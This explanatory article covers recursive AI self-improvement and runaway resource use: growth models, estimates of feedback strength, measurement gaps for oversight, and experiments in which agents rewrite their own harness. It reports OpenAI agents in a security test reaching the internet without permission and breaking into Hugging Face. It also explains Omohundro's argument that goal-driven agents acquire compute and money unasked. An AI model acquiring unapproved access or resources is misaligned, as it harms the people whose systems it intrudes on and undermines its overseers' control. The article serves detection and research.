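# Detecting self-improving AI and runaway resource use through compute, energy and money

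## What self-improvement and runaway resource use mean, and what could reveal them

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has recently become a practical matter. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Those companies are also buying chips, electricity and buildings on a very large scale. One worry is that AI progress may start to speed itself up and become too fast for people to oversee. Another is that an AI system may obtain computing power, money or access that nobody gave it. Either would probably leave traces in research records, test scores, power bills, company accounts or server logs. How much those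 traces can reveal depends on exactly what one is looking for, and the field uses its terms loosely.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

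Good's argument follows from his definition up to "could design better machines", but the explosion does not. If each machine designs a successor and the gains keep halving, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If the gains keep doubling, from 10 to 20 to 40, the total grows without limit. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the thesis in a catalogue of the field's terms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that many people had questioned Good's "unquestionably", and he recast the issue as one of returns, meaning how much new design ability results from the design ability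 put in. That is an empirical question, which Good's reasoning cannot settle.

Good also started from a machine that already surpassed every human. Today's concern starts with less capable systems, which are worse than good researchers at some things and faster at others, so the process may have no clear start date.

### Three meanings of self-improvement

In the mildest sense of self-improvement, AI is a tool for human researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind staff, gives examples that predate today's coding agents: automated search over neural-network designs, automatic tuning of training settings, and AI assistance in chip design. People decide what to try, and the software reduces the work of trying it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see this as the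 early stages of Good's loop and others as something more mundane.

In a stronger sense of self-improvement, AI does most of the research under human direction. People set the goals, divide up the computing power and judge the results, while AI systems write the code and run the experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's own progress toward this, from chatbots that produced snippets of code to agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Jack Clark of Anthropic calls the matching kind of self-improvement "prosaic". In this version, which Cunningham also quotes, the productivity of the AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-ups compound.

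Clark's "maximalist" version is an AI system that designs its own successor alone. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case and adds, "We are not there yet". In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. Their finding is limited to disclosed systems, and companies use their newest systems internally first.

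A thought experiment by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which Cunningham includes, suggests that these are not points on one scale measured by the share of work that AI does. The experiment is to remove all the humans from a sector. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which the AIs could still produce anything at all. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed progress up. A laboratory where AI systems do 95% of the working hours but only people can choose the next project has not reached even adequacy, so a rising share of AI labour is weak evidence that a laboratory is close to running without people.

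The definition in the opening sentence is wider than Anthropic's because it includes loops that involve people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, uses a still wider definition that covers everything from a model revising its own output to autonomous research. The improvement doesn't have to come from better code. Genewein and colleagues distinguish better program and hardware designs from better data and from a better division of labour among many AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by learning from data it generated, while its design stayed fixed. Counting AI-written code would not detect this kind of loop.

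### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI and was giving his own views, proposed a simpler division in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths, for example, used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with human beings, who pass on knowledge to their children but do not design better brains for them.

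Ball was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Ball asked who specifies the tasks. He suspects that very often it is human researchers working towards goals that human managers chose, which would make the speed-up weak recursion, limited by the capital that the company can raise. He still expects that weak recursion could produce faster capability gains over the coming year than any so far, and he does not assume it is harmless.

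The distinction is more useful for questions of control than for questions of speed. Chan and colleagues grant that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools. They argue that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it could take over. Iron was one input among many, so better iron could speed up only part of the work. If AI systems come to do nearly all of AI research, each advance speeds up nearly all of it. A company in which people approve every plan and AI does everything else would still count as weak recursion under Ball's definition, but its progress might accelerate sharply. Conversely, a system could design its successor unaided and gain little from doing so.

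### Two meanings of runaway resource use

An industry's use of resources can grow very quickly even when people approve every purchase. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year over the past decade. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a fraction of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Part of this growth may come from what economists call an economic feedback loop, in which sales pay for data centres and data centres make more sales possible. This loop would continue even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, as long as customers liked the product.

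Unauthorised resource acquisition, by contrast, is when an AI system obtains or uses computing power, money or access that nobody responsible for it has approved. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few hijacked servers would not show up in national electricity statistics, and a doubling of the industry's power demand does not show that any system has taken resources without approval. Meters and company accounts can track the industry's growth, but detecting unauthorised use requires comparing logs and bills with a record of what people approved.

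The standard explanation of why a machine would acquire resources that its task does not mention comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would let the robot search better for moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so both raise its expected number of wins. The goal includes no penalty for breaking into computers or robbing banks, so a system that ranks plans purely by expected wins will rank those plans highly whenever they are feasible. The robot has the same reason to improve itself by redesigning its search algorithm, since a single redesign has lasting benefits. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

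Omohundro's argument assumes a system that maximises expected success and has harmful acts among its options. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects that an algorithm's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. That seems right for an ordinary chess engine, which chooses only among legal moves. The objection is less reassuring for an agent with a command line and a network connection, because nobody has listed its possible actions. Still, Omohundro doesn't estimate how often harmful behaviour would occur, and unauthorised resource use may have a more ordinary cause, such as a badly configured test.

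### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor rises, so the doubling time shrinks. The table starts each series at 1.

| Year | Linear (add 1 a year) | Exponential (×2 a year) | Fast exponential (×4 a year) | Faster than exponential (×2, then ×3, then ×4 and so on) |
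|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 256 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 1,024 | 720 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 4,096 | 5,040 |

The steady fourfold series is ahead of the accelerating one for five years, so anyone comparing only their sizes would pick the wrong column. The acceleration shows up in the ratio of each year's value to the previous year's, which stays at 4 in the fourfold series but rises by one each year, from 2 to 7, in the last column.

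Exponential growth of a quantity *x* obeys d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, where *k* is a constant growth rate. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to *x*, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². Its solution is *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), which reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(*kx*₀). This is hyperbolic growth, the mathematical source of the word "singularity" in discussions of AI. In the table's last column, the growth rate also rises without limit, but the value stays finite in every year. No physical quantity reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before that, though they say nobody knows where the bend would come for automated AI research.

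Their own estimate of past growth shows how fast growth can be without a self-improvement loop. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a fixed level of capability requires. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 in five years. They describe the automation of AI research as having only just begun, whereas the three trends have been fairly steady for about a decade. Most of the past growth therefore came from the work of chip engineers, investors and human researchers.

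Accelerating progress is better evidence of self-improvement than fast progress, but it does not prove it. If investors raised their factor from 2.5 to 4, the product would rise from 11.25 to 18 even if AI did no more of the research than before. To attribute a speed-up to AI, one therefore has to know what else changed at the same time. A self-improvement loop can also operate without any visible acceleration. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which the growing AI workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress continues at its old rate.

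### Four questions to ask of any indicator

A leading indicator moves before the change we want to detect, and a lagging indicator moves only afterwards. Developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as they have it, but new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. A self-improvement loop in software could therefore be well under way before anything unusual appeared in building permits or national output.

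An indicator can also miss cases of self-improvement. If developers got much more capability out of the chips they already had, electricity use might stay flat throughout. Flat electricity use would therefore be very weak evidence that self-improvement wasn't happening.

Monitoring can also fail by raising false alarms. An investment boom can push up spending, chip purchases and power demand together, so alarms from all three should not count as three separate pieces of evidence. Test scores can mislead too, because success on benchmarks does not always carry over into productivity at work. A lower alarm threshold catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms, and the right threshold depends on what people will do in response to an alarm.

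Anyone can read a listed company's accounts, but much of the data that bears directly on research automation exists only inside the companies, as Chan and colleagues point out. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research is automated or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs. Giving outside experts access only partly solves this. METR had extensive access at Anthropic and could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Readers of the public version can therefore check only a fraction of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

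## When an improvement loop sustains itself

Good's argument left open how much extra design ability each gain in design ability brings. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple way to think about this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Suppose a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less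 than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down when it takes more.

### The growth equation

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. For software it can take this form:

*g* = *c* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

Here *S* is software efficiency, *g* is the yearly growth rate of *S*, *R* is research input (roughly, the number of researchers at work) and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly the problems get harder. At β = 1, doubling *S* halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce.

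As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. If *R* grows at a steady rate, *S* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, because the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty only at that rate. The ratio λ/β is the feedback strength, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. One can therefore estimate *r* from the history of human research.

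Now let AI supply all the research. On fixed hardware, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Substituting *S* for *R*, and folding the constants into one, gives:

*g* = *c*′ · *S*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate of *S* rises as *S* rises. If the two are equal, *S* grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, *S* keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

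Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. If λ = 1, then at *r* = 1.2 (β = 0.83) each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and at *r* = 0.7 (β = 1.43) each takes about 35% more.

| Doubling | Months at *r* = 0.7 | Months at *r* = 1 | Months at *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 16.2 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| 3rd | 21.7 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
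| 4th | 29.3 | 12.0 | 8.5 |
| 5th | 39.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| 6th | 53.0 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| All six | 171.5 | 72.0 | 55.0 |

The acceleration at *r* = 1.2 is easy to miss at first because the second doubling finishes only 1.3 months ahead of the steady schedule. But each doubling takes 89.1% as long as the last, so even infinitely many would take only 12/(1 − 0.891), or about 110 months, in total. The total also depends on λ. With λ = 0.5 and the same *r*, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the total is about 214 months.

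A loop with *r* below 1 can still be fast for a while. In Eth and Davidson's example, full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. At *r* = 0.7, the later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. At *r* = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Where the formula stops describing anything real

In the example with *r* = 1.2, software efficiency is about a billion times its starting value after 30 doublings, and the next doubling takes 11 days. After 60 doublings, the next one takes less than nine hours. Nobody could train, test and install a successor that quickly, so some limit that the equation leaves out must slow the growth before month 110.

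Toby Ord interprets such singularities the same way in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and he identifies one of the missing pieces as the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, as in Ord's example of a quantity *A* whose rate of change is *A* · log(*A*).

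Ord also points out that *S* measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of AI workers of the same quality. It leaves out any gain from making them more intelligent, and he treats it as something of a lower bound for that reason. (His letter *r* stands for 1 + λ − β. The threshold is again 1, but other values do not carry over: an *r* of 1.2 here, with λ = 1, is 1.17 in his notation.)

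### What weakens the loop

In the derivation, research input rises one for one with software efficiency, which would require AI to do all the research and nothing else to be scarce. If a 1% gain in efficiency instead raises research input by only θ%, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λθ − β), and growth accelerates when *r* × θ > 1. If θ is one half, *r* has to exceed 2.

Partial automation lowers θ, because the steps left to people take up a growing share of the time. A similar limit can arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that is good at improving one kind of algorithm but not another. If each uses half of the compute and AI reduces one's use to zero, total compute only halves. Progress would then come as a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI learns to improve the other half. They think gains are likely to come first where checking results takes few resources,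 such as making models run faster, and later where it takes many, such as designing new architectures.

Training a frontier model can take months. Eth and Davidson expect this delay to postpone an explosion rather than prevent it, since developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For instance, a 30-fold gain could make runs a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for making the system larger. Once runs cannot get any shorter, Ord's limit applies.

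The problems may also start to get harder more quickly, which would raise β and lower *r*. *r* has to fall to zero near a physical limit on what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson accept this but see no good reason to think the limit lies just above the first systems able to replace human researchers. They note that humans are presumably only the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

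Other loops can make up for a weak software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between different fields of research, and feedback through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. When several inputs build each other up, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all their links, which measures the combined feedback, is above 1. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields led to a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as automation advanced fast enough, which is a substantial condition.

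### Estimates of r

Most of the data behind estimates of *r* come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in algorithmic efficiency with the number of researchers in a field. Eth and Davidson give most weight to its estimate for image recognition, which has a central value of 1.4 and a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson also make a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of 4. They advise particular caution with this estimate.

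A count of researchers does not show whether the average researcher became better or worse, or whether better computers did part of the work. The image recognition figure also measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. They first raise them to a range of about 1 to 4, to account for improvements made after the main training run and for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, which it would not be in an explosion in software alone. The threshold is in the middle of the final range, so whether a fully automated loop would accelerate remains uncertain.

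### The dispute over experiment compute

The largest open disagreement is probably over how far to lower *r* or θ to account for fixed hardware. AI research uses a lot of experiment compute, the computing power that a developer spends on research trials, so a million extra AI researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues count the other 90% as experiments.

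Spending shares give a rough estimate of θ, because a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much a 1% increase in it would add to output. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same share in research, 1% more labour with the same experiments yields about 0.33% more research, so θ is about one third. For the loop to sustain itself, *r* would then have to exceed 3, which is above the top of Eth and Davidson's lower range. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, θ falls further as AI labour becomes abundant.

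Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If *S* doubles and each trial needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many trials. Labour and experiments then rise together, and θ returns to 1. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, so small trials can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a trial begins and stop it once the important results are in.

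Whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends on whether small experiments stay informative as frontier models improve. If a useful experiment always needs, say, 1% of the computing power of the largest training run, better software does not let researchers run more of them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found some support for this worry in their data, where algorithmic progress in the main phase of training was about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute to use them. But they also suggest another explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips.

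Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how well labour can replace experiment compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, so the compute bottleneck should be considered neither established nor refuted.

### Does the present loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues attempted a rough answer from published data. They split θ into the number of points of AI capability that better software adds and the extra research effort that each point brings. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks.

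They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Epoch AI's data imply that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, which is equivalent to doubling research effort every 4.5 points.

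One estimate of the actual value compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That makes *r* × θ about 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

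The true value could be even lower. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. The figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

However, the calculation could be too reassuring for at least two reasons. First, the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the authors believe that each point's value has been rising. If uplift went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, the current figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. Second, the result depends on *r*. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research inputs still tripling, *r* would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and 9% would exceed it.

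OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than Whitfill and Cunningham assumed, which would lower *r* unless algorithmic progress has sped up too. In a note published by METR, they call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is some evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it does not establish a safety margin.

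The futurist Ramez Naam is more confident. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put *r* × θ between 0.1 and 0.2. His estimate is closer to the economists' figure than it looks. A 2026 METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains replace the fourfold figure, the economists' calculation gives 0.14 to 0.28, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Much of the gap may depend on how far one trusts people's estimates of their own productivity.

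Naam also cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, whereas extrapolating from benchmark scores would suggest a length of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are good evidence that full automation is some way off, but weaker evidence about θ, because an AI system that often needs help can still save researchers a lot of time. Naam grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

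### Crossing the threshold before it shows

Mikhail Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that an AI research system can cross the threshold before this shows in capability curves. His test is whether χ*a*/σ is above 1. Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, security checks and deployment, and σ, the hardening rate, is how quickly further progress gets harder. If one measures capability by the logarithm of *S*, χ*a* corresponds to λθ and σ to β, so Burtsev's ratio is *r* × θ again. He also includes a delay between an improvement and the better research that results.

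This number does not include the speed of progress, so more money or chips would not necessarily change it. Just above the threshold, amplification starts very slowly. Suppose the number is 1.05, software efficiency is doubling every 12 months and the delay is half a year. By Burtsev's equation, the growth rate rises by only 2% to 3% over the next year, so the doubling time falls from 12 months to about 11.7. No existing measure of capability could reliably detect that change.

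The claim follows from the mathematics, but how much it matters depends on how the crossing happens. If a new generation of models took the number straight to 2, the doubling time in the same example would fall to about nine months within a year, which people might well notice. Burtsev also shows that the delay limits the pace from then on, so once research is very fast, adding more of it hardly speeds up the amplification unless the development cycle gets shorter too. The self-amplifying phase can also end, because hardening may overtake the gains until a new research approach opens up easier problems.

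Several developers can together form a self-sustaining loop even when none of them has one alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's published methods, tools or former staff. The combined number is 1.1, but an inspector who checked each laboratory's internal loop separately would pass both.

### Thorstad's objections

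The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the larger claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He grants that machines might reach roughly human intelligence, and focuses on growth after that.

Thorstad first argues that defenders of the singularity have not met their burden of proof. Accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and many processes that grow quickly for a time level off. A well-known model from 1960 closely fitted the history of world population but projected an infinite population by 2026. Chalmers, for instance, supports his proportionality thesis by contrasting Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing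 cannot show that returns stay high after the easy discoveries are gone. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, doubling the capacity of chips about every two years, but their research productivity fell by a factor of 18. His third is that a single bottleneck is enough to slow overall improvement. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest cannot be reduced, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster. The fourth is physical limits, such as the heat a chip can withstand. The fifth is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential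 growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

The work on growth models addresses several of these points, though it was not a direct reply to Thorstad. Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but it does not show that *r* is below 1. For Moore's law, Eth and Davidson report that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these figures may be somewhat too high. Even so, an *r* well above 1 is compatible with an 18-fold fall in productivity if research input grew enough over the period.

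The fifth objection does not settle the matter either. The ECI also rises only linearly when computing power grows exponentially, and Cunningham and colleagues account for this in their calculation. Their threshold depends on how much an extra point helps research, and rescaling the index does not change it.

The objections about bottlenecks and physical limits seem right, and Ord's work on generation time strengthens them. But they are much stronger objections to endless growth than to a few years of acceleration followed by a plateau, which Thorstad does not try to rule out. A tenfold speed-up that then levelled off would not meet his standard, but anyone monitoring AI development would still want to know about it early.

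### What has to be measured

A capability curve alone is not enough to estimate *r* or θ, because many combinations of the two produce the same curve. The models require the quantities below. The first four come from the data requests of Cunningham and colleagues, and the last three from Burtsev.

| Quantity | What it is needed for | Main gap, or a way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Top half of *r* | Training compute of models since 2024 is uncertain |
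| Growth in research input, weighted by spending | Bottom half of *r* | No public data on spending on AI agents used for research |
| Research effort gained per point of capability | θ | Mostly self-reported uplift; no trial compares successive models |
| How well AI labour can replace experiment compute | Whether θ falls as AI labour grows | The one direct attempt was inconclusive |
| Share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model | χ, and so θ | Records of which changes pass testing and enter training |
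| Time from an improvement to its use in research | Speed of amplification | Dates of internal releases and later training runs |
| Transfer of improvements between developers | Whether the industry's combined loop exceeds 1 | Shared code, published methods and movement of staff |

The most informative study of experiment compute would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would interfere with work that developers consider urgent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest less disruptive alternatives, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but these managers already decide how to divide a budget between researchers and computing power.

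## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Most of these quantities are hard to measure inside a large company, where models, staff and chips all change at once. A small closed loop is easier to study. Researchers let an AI system propose changes to an AI system, test each change automatically, keep the ones that help and repeat the process, while holding everything else constant.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

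Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which predates today's language models, is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Such proofs are generally impractical, as Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, so later systems test their rewrites instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It evaluates them on software engineering tasks, assuming that a better software engineer will also write better changes to itself. Among later systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to build on by how well that agent's descendants perform, and HyperAgents lets agents also rewrite the routine that proposes the rewrites.

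Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, developed a system called AIDE². It leaves its language models unchanged and rewrites the harness, the code around a model that determines what to try next, what goes into each prompt and how to check the results. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a piece of code to improve a score until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. If the rewritten agent gets a better grade than the best so far, the outer loop edits that version next.

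The research agent sees only a public score, but its grade comes from private data. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

Srikanth and colleagues set four requirements. A single run must produce several improvements, because one good rewrite could be luck. Every agent must have the same budget. The gains must hold on tasks that weren't used to choose the rewrites. The result must also compare well with a strong human-built agent, since a loop that starts from weak code may only reproduce what engineers already know.

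### Why the budget has to stay fixed

Suppose that agent B is a rewrite of agent A, and that the two get these (invented) scores on a set of coding problems:

| Budget per run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 70 | 68 |
| $20 | 78 | 76 |

B is worse than A when both spend $5 a run and when both spend $20. It appears 6 points better if A spends $5 and B spends $20, but the whole gain comes from the extra spending. If a loop accepted B, every later run would cost four times as much, and the loop would not have found a better method. A fixed set of chips could also run only a quarter as many agents, whereas a self-sustaining loop needs to run more.

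In AIDE², too, the same final agent scored higher when it had more money and time. Its score on ALE-Bench, a benchmark built from programming contests, rose from 1,790 to 1,858 when Srikanth and colleagues raised its budget from $5 to $20 a run and its time limit from 12 to 36 hours.

However, a fixed budget for each agent does not account for the cost of the whole search, because the loop had to try about a hundred agents to find the final one. Srikanth and colleagues publish the budgets for single runs but no total, and they say that repeating the experiment further would be prohibitively expensive. Whether the search paid for itself depends on how much people use the improved agent afterwards.

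### What AIDE² achieved

In the main run, which lasted eight days, the loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A human-built agent that Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749. The outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and every research agent ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Two further runs accepted fewer rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

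The grades alone are fairly weak evidence. The average accepted rewrite gained about 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. Picking the best of many noisy grades will push the top grade up even if no rewrite helps. Four outside benchmarks, which had no influence on the selection, give a better test (the figures after ± are standard errors):

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent at step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
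|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest algorithms) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting code) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

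The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the gains transferred. The evidence that it beats the human-built agent is weaker. The two are level on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about one standard error. The final agent has a clear lead on ALE-Bench, but the starting agent did as well there as the human-built one, which suggests that the human-built agent wasn't a strong baseline for that kind of task. The weather result is large, but it comes from three runs of a single task.

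The table also suggests that the gains levelled off. On three of the four benchmarks, nearly all the improvement came by step 47, and only ALE-Bench improved substantially after that. The private grade kept rising until step 85, so anyone watching only that grade would have overestimated how broadly the system was still improving.

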